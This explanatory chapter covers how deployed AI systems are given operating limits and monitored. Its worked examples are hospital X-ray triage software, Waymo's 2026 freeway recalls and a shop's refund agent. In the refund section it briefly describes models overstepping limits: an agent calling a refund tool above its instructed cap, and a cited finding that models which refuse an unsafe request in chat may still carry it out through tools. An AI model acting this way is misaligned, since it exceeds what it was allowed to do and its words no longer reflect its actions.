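The test's guarantee concerns the average error since monitoring began, and a long average changes slowly. Suppose the developer has pooled 2,000 pneumonia cases from several hospitals and found a miss rate of 0.10. With δ₁ set at 2.5%, a standard formula called Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper bound:

U = 0.10 + √(ln(1 / 0.025) / (2 × 2,000)) = 0.13

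A tolerance of 0.05 puts the alarm line at 0.18. (With only the 500 cases from the developer's first test, it would be at 0.21.)

The software runs normally for 100 days, then its miss rate jumps to 0.30. After d more days, the running average is:

(100 × 0.10 + d × 0.30) / (100 + d)

The average takes 67 days to reach 0.18. The alarm would come later, because the lower bound L is below the average. By day 67, the software would have missed about 270 more cases of pneumonia than usual. After a full year of normal operation, the average would take about 245 days to reach 0.18.

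One remedy is a sliding window, which drops old results. If the hospital averages only the last 13 days, the same jump takes the average past 0.18 on the sixth day. But 260 cases give a noisier average than several thousand, and the guarantee for the running average doesn't cover a window that the hospital checks every day. The hospital must therefore set a stricter threshold or accept more false alarms. It should also compare each window with the original test, because a slow decline would never look large if each window were compared only with the one before.

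Change-point tests are designed to find the moment when a process changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a simple way to build one, which is to start a new copy of their test at every step and raise an alarm when any copy does. The copy that starts on the day of the jump has no earlier good results to offset the bad ones. However, this method gives a weaker guarantee against false alarms. With an allowance of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. If each step is a day, an allowance of 2.5% guarantees an average of only 40 days. To guarantee an average of a year, the hospital has to set δ at 1/365, and this stricter test needs more evidence to raise an alarm.

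Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give an approximate formula for the number of cases a new test needs when the error is already too high:

t ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λΔ − ψ(λ)v)

Here Δ is the distance from the new error to the alarm line (0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12), v is the variance of a single result (0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21), λ is a setting between 0 and 1, and ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ. The best λ for this jump, about 0.36, gives 147 cases with δ at 2.5% and 235 cases with δ at 1/365. If the baseline bound is right, the hospital would therefore get its alarm after about 12 days instead of more than 67. The hospital can't know the best λ beforehand, so the real delay would be somewhat longer.

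*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-point test to harmful shifts. Its expected delay is also shorter when the rise in error is larger. All of these methods will take a long time to detect a small loss of sensitivity.

### When only a few cases have labels

Many deployers can afford to check only a sample of cases. Zhang and colleagues developed prediction-powered risk monitoring for this situation. A second model supplies provisional labels for the unchecked cases, and the checked cases show how misleading those labels are. The estimated error at each step is:

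R = ηA + B − ηC

- A is the monitored model's error on the unchecked cases, scored against the provisional labels.
- B is its error on the checked cases, scored against the true labels.
- C is its error on the same checked cases, scored against the provisional labels.
- η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. At zero, only the true labels count.

Suppose the X-ray software disagrees with a second model on 45 of 300 unchecked films, so A is 0.15. On 100 checked films, the software is wrong on 12 and disagrees with the second model on 10. With η at 1, the estimate is 0.15 + 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.17. The provisional labels understated the error rate on the checked films by 0.02, so the formula adds 0.02 to the 0.15 from the unchecked films.

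On average the estimate is correct even if the second model is poor, because its mistakes affect A and C equally and cancel out. This requires the checked films to be a random sample of the same stream and the user to set η from earlier data only. Zhang and colleagues then feed the estimates into the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the same guarantee against false alarms.

A poor second model makes the estimate less precise. For example, with one checked and 15 unchecked cases per step, and true and provisional error rates both at 0.30, each estimate has a variance of 0.21 when it uses the true labels alone. If the true and provisional errors have a correlation of 0.8, setting η to 1 reduces the variance to 0.098. With a correlation of 0.5, the same setting raises it to 0.224, so lowering η to 0.47 is better, giving 0.161. Zhang and colleagues adjust η automatically from the last 60 steps.

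They used one checked and 15 unchecked cases per step in two main experiments. In the first, they gradually added noise to photographs that a network had to classify. In the second, they gave a small language model harder questions from step 200 onwards. The table shows roughly when each event occurred.

| | Noisy photographs | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| True error passes the limit | Step 600 | Step 280 |
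| Alarm with both kinds of label | Step 760 | Step 500 |
| Alarm with true labels only | Step 800 | Step 530 |

The provisional labels cut the delay from 200 steps to 160 in the first experiment and from 250 to 220 in the second. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm on the photographs. Provisional labels from a better second model helped more. When GPT-4.1 supplied them for the questions, the alarm came at about step 450.

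The gains are useful but modest, and Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. A hospital that allowed 5% would wait longer with either method. If it already had a second X-ray program, the method would probably still be worthwhile, since running that program on more films costs little. The hospital would still have to obtain true labels regularly.

### Tests for drift in the inputs

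When there are no labels, the usual approach is to compare recent inputs or outputs with older ones. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry sources and found many such tests in use. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the value at which the shares of two sets of numbers falling below it differ most. For patients' ages, that value might be 60, with 40% of patients younger than that in the developer's test and 44% this month. The chi-square test compares categories, such as scanner models. Other methods train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and raise an alert if it does better than chance.

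Large samples make these tests too sensitive. With 2,500 films from the developer's test and 12,000 from one month at the hospital, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alert at the 5% level for any gap above three percentage points. The four-point difference in age would therefore count as drift, although it would hardly affect the software's performance.

They can also react more strongly to a harmless change than to a harmful one. Suppose the hospital tracks the number of films the software flags, normally 56 a day. If the walk-in clinic changes the mix of cases and sensitivity falls to 0.82, the average drops only to 54.4. With the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection as before, the hospital would need about 116 days to detect that drop. If instead the share of films with pneumonia falls from 5% to 4% and sensitivity stays the same, which is harmless, the average drops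 to 52.8, and the hospital would need only about 29 days to detect it.

### D3M: using disagreement in place of labels

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tried to build a label-free method that reacts only to harmful shifts. Their method, D3M, relies on the fact that many slightly different models can fit the same training data about equally well. When these models agree on a new case, the training data probably determined the answer, but when they disagree, the deployed model's answer may be partly guesswork.

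1. Train: the developer builds a model whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single one.
2. Calibrate: the developer takes a batch of familiar cases that the model did not train on, and draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers from those ranges. For each set, it calculates the share of cases on which the set disagrees with the model's own answers, and it records the highest share. It repeats this for 1,000 batches to learn how much disagreement is normal.
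3. Deploy: the user makes the same calculation on a batch of new cases. If the highest disagreement is above, say, 95% of the recorded values, D3M raises an alert.

If 95% of normal batches had a highest disagreement below 12%, for example, 24 disagreements in a batch of 200 would be enough.

After calibration, D3M needs neither labels nor the training data, which helps if those data contain private medical records. But it needs access to the model's last layer, so a hospital couldn't add it to a closed commercial product. The developer would have to build it in.

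Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, using a model that predicts death within 14 days of admission. In one test, they trained the model on admissions before 2018 and applied it to each half-year until the end of 2021. The model's performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alerts compared with the other methods. In another test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died within 14 days, and applied it to data with growing numbers of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. The model's performance fell clearly, and D3M detected this about as well as the best alternatives.

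The first result is more informative. Every method detected the change in age, but that change was extreme, and a useful monitor must also run for years without false alarms.

D3M also needs reasonably large batches. On heart-disease records with a known harmful shift, it detected the shift 38% of the time with 10 cases, 69% with 50 and 99% with 200. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs in which false alarms on familiar data stayed below 10%, and repeated the process until they had ten. A developer should make the same check after calibration and start again if the false-alarm rate is too high.

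The mathematical argument for D3M covers an idealised version of the method with two possible answers. It assumes that the right answer for any given input stays the same and that the new inputs are not too different from the old ones. If a new strain of pneumonia produced a faint shadow that had always been harmless, all the alternative models might agree that such films were clear, and D3M would raise no alert. D3M can also miss a harmful shift when the base model is poorly trained. Disagreement may already be so high on familiar cases that the shift doesn't raise it further, and D3M then detects the shift no more often than it raises false alarms.

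A label-free alert is therefore best treated as a reason to obtain labels quickly. If D3M raised an alert at the hospital, staff could speed up the final diagnoses for that week's films and calculate sensitivity directly.

### Labels that give a false picture

Having labels doesn't solve the problem if the labelled cases differ from the rest. Late labels can cause this. Suppose that at the end of a month, the hospital knows the final diagnosis for 90% of the walk-in clinic's severe cases but only 30% of its mild ones, because patients with mild illness return for follow-up later. Severe cases then make up 56% of the labelled cases instead of 30%, and measured sensitivity is:

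0.56 × 0.96 + 0.44 × 0.76 = 0.87

The true figure is 0.82. The hospital can avoid the error by scoring each week's films only after a fixed period, such as 30 days, by which time nearly all the diagnoses are available. That adds 30 days to every delay calculated so far.

A worse problem arises if mainly the flagged films get labels. A radiologist may order a CT scan for a flagged patient and send an unflagged one home. The software misses two cases on an average day, and perhaps only one of them ever comes to light. The hospital then counts 18 detections among 19 known cases, a sensitivity of 0.95. If true sensitivity fell to 0.80, it would count 16 detections and two known misses, a measured sensitivity of 0.89, which is still above the limit.

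To correct this, the hospital can select unflagged films at random and check those patients fully. If it checks 10% of them, about 34 a day, it will find a missed case every five days on average, and each case found represents about ten missed among all unflagged films. After 90 days, it would expect to have found 18. If the true sensitivity is 0.90, the 95% interval would then run from about 0.86 to 0.94. This is a lot of work for a rough estimate, but the hospital cannot get a better one from flagged patients alone, however much data it collects.

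When a model predicts an event that treatment can prevent, successful treatment can make the model look less accurate. Suppose a model identifies 100 patients at high risk of death, and 40 of them would die without extra care. Doctors act on the warnings and save 20. The records now show 20 deaths among the 100, so the model's precision appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%. It would appear to fall further if the doctors saved more patients. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk. Leest and colleagues describe this kind of effect as a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape its future inputs.

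The X-ray software mostly avoids this problem because the pneumonia is already there when the radiographer takes the image. For a model that predicts future events, the hospital can record which patients received treatment and why, or score the model against something treatment can't change, such as the result of a blood test taken before treatment began. A period of silent use also avoids the problem.

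### What practitioners monitor, and how they explain an alert

Industry often relies on monitoring drift in the input data. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, this drift made up 26% of the monitored aspects in industry sources, such as blogs and white papers, compared with 18% in academic ones. A shortage of labels probably explains part of the difference. Industry sources cited it as a reason for their approach more often than academic ones (8% against 3%), and Naveed and colleagues note that academic work often assumes labels are available.

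Only one of the 136 sources monitored business value and user engagement. The hospital's equivalent would be the time from film to first antibiotic.

Even a correct alert rarely shows what caused the change. Leest and colleagues, who reviewed 94 studies, give the example of an online shop that predicts which customers will leave. Visits by younger users suddenly drop, and a drift test raises an alert. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has changed the mix of visitors for a few days, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger customers behave, the model may need retraining. If someone has altered a data format and corrupted the inputs, the engineers need to fix the fault. The statistics look the same in all three cases, so the engineers need the campaign calendar, news of the market and the data system's error logs to tell them apart.

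According to Leest and colleagues, such knowledge often exists only in chat messages and private notes. The hospital can instead keep a dated list of events that could affect the software, including scanner repairs, software updates, new clinics and changes in how doctors record diagnoses. When an alert arrives, staff can check the list for an event shortly before the change began.

Breaking the result down by group narrows the search further. Suppose overall sensitivity has fallen to 0.82. If the software still flags 96% of severe cases and 76% of mild ones, the mix of patients has changed, and the list may show that a walk-in clinic opened that month. If it now flags 87% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones, those lower rates would give 0.82 even with the original mix of patients, so the hospital should look first at the scanners and the software version.

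## What to do when a limit is crossed

Finding out why sensitivity has fallen can take weeks, and the hospital can't wait that long to decide what to do with the next film. It should make most of that decision before any alert arrives. If an alert appears at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, when the head of radiology is asleep and the developer's help desk is closed until Monday, a radiographer who doesn't know whether she may switch the software off will probably let it run. On a weekday, the alert may reach the manager who chose the software, who has a reason to explain the alert away.

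Under Measure 2.5, NIST suggests five kinds of action to take after an alert: alerting other people involved before the system acts, asking a person to review the action afterwards, warning users that the system is outside its validity limits, tracing and limiting errors that may have spread, and logging what happened. NIST leaves the choice to the organisation. The choice depends mainly on how much harm a wrong output could do before somebody corrects it, and on what happens to the case if the system doesn't handle it.

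### Choosing a response

The mildest response is to log the event and let the software continue. This suits weak evidence, such as an alert that a film looks unusual when the patient meets every stated condition. A flag only changes the order in which radiologists read films, so a wrong one does little harm.

The hospital should also log every film it holds back. Each entry should include a link to the image, the values in its fields, the rule that stopped it, and the version numbers of the software and the record, so that somebody can repeat the case later. Suppose the log has 720 entries after 90 days: 500 bedside films, 160 with an empty posture field, and 60 from patients over 75 on scanner B. Most of the 160 probably show standing patients, so somebody should correct the scanner's settings. The hospital can use the count of bedside films to estimate how many patients might benefit if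 the developer validated the software for such films.

A warning is useful if the user can act differently because of it. A radiologist can't act on "Unusual film" but can act on "This patient may have been lying down, so ignore the absence of a flag." Frequent false alarms will make users less likely to heed either warning.

Human review works when a person can correct the output before it does harm. Review after the action, which NIST suggests, is enough for an X-ray flag because a radiologist reads the film anyway, but it would come too late for a car that has already driven into a closed lane.

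Refusing a case makes sense when a reliable check shows that it lies outside a limit and someone else can handle it. At the hospital, a refused film waits in the ordinary queue. In the Thai eye clinics, a patient whose image was refused might have to travel to another clinic, so refusal was a much greater burden on patients there.

A fallback is the safe behaviour, prepared in advance, that a system or its operators switch to when a limit is crossed. The hospital's fallback is to read films in order of arrival. A car might slow down, pull over or stop, though stopping in a busy freeway lane is itself dangerous. Fallbacks can also get worse over time. If the hospital has cut its staff since it bought the software, the ordinary queue may now take seven hours instead of four. NIST recommends practising incident plans and measuring response times, which the hospital could do by hiding the flags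 for one day a year.

Suspending the whole system is appropriate when nobody can tell which cases a fault affects, for instance after an unrecorded software update. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on responding to risks, advises organisations to set thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system, plan for backups, and consider which other processes depend on it.

Crossing a performance limit should not always lead to suspension. With the waits assumed earlier, one hour for flagged films and four and a half for unflagged ones, a sensitivity of 0.82 gives patients with pneumonia an average wait of:

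0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 4.5 = 1.63 hours

Switching the software off would increase the delay to four hours. The hospital would do better to keep the flags and protect the patients the software now misses, perhaps by having a radiologist read every film from the walk-in clinic within two hours. This is true only if radiologists read unflagged films as carefully as flagged ones. If they have come to treat the absence of a flag as a sign of health, a miss does more harm than a delay, and suspending the software may be right.

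### A response table for the X-ray software

The hospital can put its decisions in a table and attach it to the record:

| Trigger | Whom to tell | Time allowed | Action | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film outside a technical limit, or an empty field | Radiographer | Immediate | Hold the film back, log it and leave it in the ordinary queue | None: affects one film |
| No flags for two hours in the daytime | Duty radiologist and IT desk | 15 minutes | Read films in order of arrival | 20 stored films give the expected results |
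| Flagged film still unread after three hours | Duty radiologist, then head of radiology | 30 minutes | Call in a second radiologist | Flagged films wait under an hour for a full shift |
| Software version differs from the record | Head of radiology and IT desk | One hour | Hide the flags and run the software silently | New test results and an updated record |
| Severe cases below 50% of pneumonia in a month | Head of radiology | Two working days | Calculate sensitivity by severity; read walk-in films within two hours | Sensitivity passes a new test on the current mix |
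| Alarm for sensitivity below 0.85 | Head of radiology and developer | One working day | Warn radiologists, protect the affected group and look for the cause | Software flags at least 322 of 363 new pneumonia cases |
| Harm to a patient after a missed or late flag | Head of radiology, patient-safety officer and developer | Same day | Keep the film, output and logs; decide whether to report | Patient-safety officer accepts the explanation and the remedy |

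The second trigger needs no labels. With 56 flags in a ten-hour day, the hospital expects about 11 in two hours. If flags arrive at random, the chance of seeing none is about one in 70,000, so two hours without a flag almost certainly means a fault.

The return condition for sensitivity is tested on 363 cases, the number given by the earlier formula for a subgroup test. If the software flags at least 322 of them, the lower end of the 95% interval is above 0.85. All the cases must date from after the repair. Collecting them takes about 18 days, plus the wait for final diagnoses. If the hospital has hidden the flags, it can collect the cases while the software runs silently.

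### How human review can fail

If an organisation writes "human review" in every row of such a table, as many would be tempted to do, its staff may not have time for all the reviews. The hospital's radiologist has time for 60 urgent films a day, and the software already flags 56. If the monitor for unusual films adds another 27, the radiologist must either leave 23 waiting or cut the time for each film from ten minutes to about seven.

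A reviewer also needs information and authority. A radiologist who sees only the word "unusual" doesn't know whether to check the patient's posture or the scanner. A junior doctor may see the error but not feel able to overrule a system that the head of the department chose. Under Measure 2.4, NIST asks organisations to verify that human overseers have clear responsibilities and training, which helps with authority and skill but doesn't give reviewers more time.

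The hospital can test its review by adding 20 stored films that the software is known to get wrong. If the reviewers correct only eight, the review removes 40% of such errors. Asking reviewers to write down their own reading before they see the software's answer may help, because it stops them from simply agreeing with the software.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, recalled its driverless cars over three kinds of road hazard in 2026. It owns all the cars, so a recall meant changing their software or where they may drive. Waymo reported each recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

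| | Flooded roads | Construction zones | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | May | June | November |
| Vehicles | 3,791 | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Incidents | 1, on April 20 | 13, from April 11 to May 18 | 11, from October 1 to November 9 |
| Failure | Car detected the water but did not stop | Cars missed closure signs or drove between cones | Cars entered closed lanes |
| Interim restriction | Weather rules and map changes | Limits on freeway driving, imposed twice | No driverless freeway rides |
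| Final remedy | Still in development in May | Software, June 16 to 29 | Still in development in November |

In the flood case, the car detected the hazard but failed to respond properly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, and carried on at reduced speed. That day, Waymo restricted its cars at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood, which it described as a change to the "approved scope of operation". NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report to describe the final remedy.

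NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the two groups of incidents that led to the construction-zone recall. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It concluded that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

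Waymo then changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. The company also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25.

The incidents continued in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, without collisions or injuries. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the recall notice on a November 6 software update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The three incidents on November 9, in which cars entered coned-off lanes, happened after that update.

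California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

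### Why the June remedy was not enough

Cars still entered closed lanes after the June remedy, and the technical reason isn't clear from the incidents. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall also covers the sixth, which may be part of the explanation. It can't be the whole explanation if any of the cars that entered closed lanes in the autumn were fifth-generation, because every affected car had received the June software.

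The condition for return may be a more general weakness. The version of the construction-zone report that Waymo sent to NHTSA on July 2 gives the dates of the update but no number of closures that the cars had to handle correctly before passengers could use freeways again. Waymo may have tested this without describing the tests in that version.

The autumn figures give a rough idea of how much evidence a return to freeways would need. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every five days. If a new update changed nothing and incidents happened independently, Waymo would still have a 5% chance of going two weeks without one. To show with the same confidence that the rate had fallen by 90%, it would need about 20 weeks without an incident, with as much freeway driving as before. It would actually need longer, because incidents aren't fully independent: several cars can enter the same closure,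 as they did in May.

California now wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it reopens freeways to driverless service, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect this evidence without carrying passengers in driverless cars there.

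Waymo's best argument against a long suspension is its claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is also true on freeways, some passengers will be less safe in the cars they take instead. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, including city streets, and is weak evidence of the danger to a worker standing in a closed lane. Restricting only freeway rides seems proportionate, because rides on other streets can continue.

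NHTSA is also investigating whether an earlier Waymo software update failed. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that let cars stop for a school bus and then set off while the bus's lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

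### What the filings reveal about Waymo's stated conditions

The flood report shows that Waymo has an approved scope of operation and that Waymo narrowed it. Neither that report nor the one on construction zones includes the full scope, so readers can only infer whether closed freeway lanes fell within it.

The remedy depends on whether closed lanes were inside the operating limits. If they were outside, the cars failed to detect that they were leaving their limits, and Waymo needs a better monitor and fallback. If they were inside, Waymo had accepted them on evidence that proved too weak, and it needs better driving software or narrower conditions. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* concludes that the service was not ready for freeways, but Waymo does not say this in the reports.

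### Narrowing or extending the stated conditions

After the immediate response, an organisation can stop using the system in the conditions where it failed, or improve it and validate it for those conditions. Restricting use is quicker because the organisation needs evidence of a problem but doesn't have to show that the system works in new conditions. For example, the hospital could stop using the software on films from the walk-in clinic. If severe cases again made up 70% of the remaining pneumonia cases, sensitivity would return to 0.90.

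The new limit has to be one that somebody can check, so it often excludes more than the problem cases. Waymo can't list flooded roads before it rains, so it used weather and location as substitutes. It could map the planned Phoenix closures, but workers can set out cones at short notice, and a car that fails to recognise cones can reliably stay out of closed lanes only by avoiding freeways. The hospital's restriction would also remove flags that work well for severely ill patients at the walk-in clinic.

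NIST also suggests modifying a system over time to extend its valid range. Bedside films are an obvious extension for the X-ray software, which flagged only 60 of 100 pneumonia cases among them. The developer would have to improve the model, test it on new bedside films, and repeat the tests on standing patients in case the new version does worse on them.

The hospital's log can provide some of the test films. If 10% of the 500 bedside films logged every 90 days show pneumonia, that gives 50 cases. Collecting 363 would take one hospital almost two years, so several hospitals would have to pool their films. Until the results are available, bedside films should stay outside the limits.

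### Approving an extension in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new authorisation for changes that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

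The X-ray developer could use such a plan to add a third scanner. The protocol might require the software to flag at least 322 of 363 pneumonia cases from the new scanner, with no loss of sensitivity on the other two scanners. If it flagged only 315, the developer could not release the change under the plan. Setting the pass mark before anyone has seen the results makes it harder to lower afterwards.

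A plan has to keep the device within its intended use, so the developer could not use one to turn software that prioritises films into software that declares them normal. When an approved change arrives, the hospital should obtain the test results, check the new scanner with its own staff and patients, and update its record before it accepts films from that scanner.

The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. If the provider specified a change at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation, the change does not count as a substantial modification and requires no new assessment.

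### Reporting serious incidents

The law requires some responses. Under US device rules, a hospital must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days about a death that a device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a serious injury to the manufacturer. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but only five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

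The EU AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Deployers must inform the provider immediately. Most incidents involving medical devices will still be reported under the device rules, and the Act requires additional reports only for incidents that breach duties protecting fundamental rights.

Road-safety recalls can begin before anyone is hurt. US manufacturers must report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. Waymo decided on the construction-zone recall on June 8 and reported it on June 12, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement (2026).

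A missed pneumonia that a radiologist finds two hours later would usually fall below the threshold for a medical report, but it is still worth sharing. NIST recommends sending errors and near-misses to incident databases and to other organisations with similar systems. If one film in 10,000 shows a heart on the right side, the hospital, which takes 146,000 films a year, would see about 15 such patients, fewer than one of them with pneumonia. That is too few to measure the software's sensitivity for this group, but 100 hospitals of the same size would together see about 70 such pneumonia cases a year.

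### How a record decays

The easiest way to stop an alert is to move the limit. Suppose sensitivity falls to 0.84, and the hospital lowers its limit from 0.85 to 0.83 because the software still seems useful. Later it measures 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78, and each time it sets the limit 0.01 below the latest figure, ending at 0.77. Each change allows only 0.4 more missed cases a day, but at a sensitivity of 0.77 the software misses 4.6 of the day's 20 pneumonia cases, compared with 3 at the original limit. That is 584 more missed cases a year.

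The record's limits now follow the software's performance, so they can no longer show when that performance has become unacceptable. This is easy to miss because the alerts have stopped and the record still looks well kept, with a recent date and an owner's name. A condition limit can loosen in the same way if the hospital accepts slightly more underexposed films whenever staff complain about refusals.

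New evidence can justify a looser limit, as when a larger test widened the permitted range of exposure. A hospital may also openly decide to accept more missed cases if it explains what patients gain in return. If the problem is false alarms, the hospital should keep the performance limit unchanged and either collect more cases before each alert or change the alert threshold.

The record should list each change to a limit with the old value, the new value and the evidence gathered since the last change. Somebody outside the radiology department should approve the change. If the hospital needs a temporary exception, it can have the exception expire after a set period, such as 30 days, after which the old limit returns unless new results support the change. An assessor can then compare successive versions of the record and look for limits that were loosened without a new test.

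## Setting and monitoring conditions for general-purpose models and agents

An assessor can compare successive versions of the X-ray record because the software does one task and changes only when its developer releases an update. This procedure works less well for language models. Companies use the same model to answer customers, write code or summarise contracts. Many also run models as agents, which choose and carry out actions by calling tools, such as a program that looks up an order or pays a refund.

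Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle its 500 refund requests a day. Customers can type anything into a chat window, whereas an X-ray file has a specific field for the patient's age. The model's developer didn't choose a particular use for the model before release, so it never tested the model on the shop's refund policy. The model may give different answers to the same request, and the company that runs it may change it without telling the shop.

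Operating conditions are more useful when an agent consistently fails on the same kind of request. Suppose two agents each handle 90% of a shop's test requests correctly. The first fails on every request involving gift cards, which make up the other 10%, while the second fails at random on one request in ten. The shop can exclude gift cards and use the first agent, but no condition would exclude the second agent's errors.

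Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running each task several times:

consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks

p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. The gift-card agent has a p of either 1 or 0 on every task, so it scores 1. The other agent has a p of 0.9 on every task and scores 0.64. The team ran 15 models five times per task, on general office-style tasks and on simulated customer service for an airline. Consistency was low for all of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, even though the team had turned off deliberate randomness where possible. Many models also did worse when the team only reworded the instructions. In the customer-service tests, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Newer models are now available, so the shop should repeat the measurement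 on the one it plans to use.

### What one deployment can fix

The shop can fix most of the conditions around the model, though it can't list every message a customer might send. These conditions include the model version, its instructions, the tools it can call, the data it can read, the languages, the users, how much it can spend, how long a task can be and when a person must approve.

Task length matters because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it completes ten steps without an error 90% of the time, but 50 steps only 61% of the time. Companies seem to have learned this from experience. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Of the surveyed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in.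 Teams also restricted what their agents could do. One let its agent write bug reports for engineers but gave it no means of changing the live system.

The shop should build a limit into a tool wherever it can, instead of relying on the instructions. If the instructions forbid refunds above $100, the model may still call the refund tool with $400. A tool that rejects refunds above $100 enforces the limit whatever the model does. Testing only the agent's replies would not reveal a forbidden tool call; *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that models that refuse an unsafe request in conversation may still carry it out through a tool.

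### A specification for the refund agent

The shop's record needs the same fields as the hospital's, but the conditions look different:

| Condition | Stated limit | Can software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One dated version | Partly: the shop can request it, but can only observe whether it stays the same |
| Text the model works from | Instructions version 12, refund policy version 5 | Yes |
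| Tools | Look up an order, read the policy, pay a refund, pass a case to staff | Yes |
| Data | The signed-in customer's own orders | Yes |
| Users | Account holders | Partly: software checks the login but not who is typing |
| Languages | English and Spanish | Partly: language detection makes mistakes on short messages |
| Length | At most ten tool calls per request | Yes |
| Spending | $15,000 a day in total | Yes |
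| Approval | A member of staff approves each refund above $100 | Partly: software can require a click but not a careful reading |
| Subject | Refunds for the shop's own orders | No, only observed |
| Replies | Each reply matches what the tools did | No, only observed |
| Performance | At most 3% of decisions wrong | No, only observed |

Even an enforced limit may protect the shop less than it appears to. On a normal day, the agent pays 300 refunds averaging $40, or $12,000. If a fault made it approve every request, the daily limit would stop it after 375 requests. It should have refused about 150 of those, so the shop would lose about $6,000, compared with $8,000 without the limit. An hourly limit would stop the payments sooner. Neither limit helps a customer whose valid request the agent refuses, so the shop also has to check for wrong refusals.

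### What NIST found about monitoring

In March 2026 NIST published a report on this kind of monitoring, numbered AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 participants. The report sorts monitoring into six categories, which the shop could use as a checklist:

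| Category | What it covers | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of refund decisions that are wrong |
| Operations | Whether the service runs consistently | Failed calls to the order database |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether staff read a case before approving it |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Attempts to collect another customer's refund |
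| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Refunds paid after a legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether some groups of customers get more wrong refusals |

Workshop participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against and often didn't know what to measure. It is also hard to build monitoring tools that many organisations can share, because each use needs its own measures.

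Developers and deployers each lack information that the other has. A developer may not learn how people use its model unless deployers monitor that use and report back. Deployers usually can't see the training data or the model's internal workings. Privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent either side from sharing its logs.

One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The shop can solve that problem itself with a response table like the hospital's. It can't write the missing standards, and it can't make the model's developer share information except perhaps through a contract.

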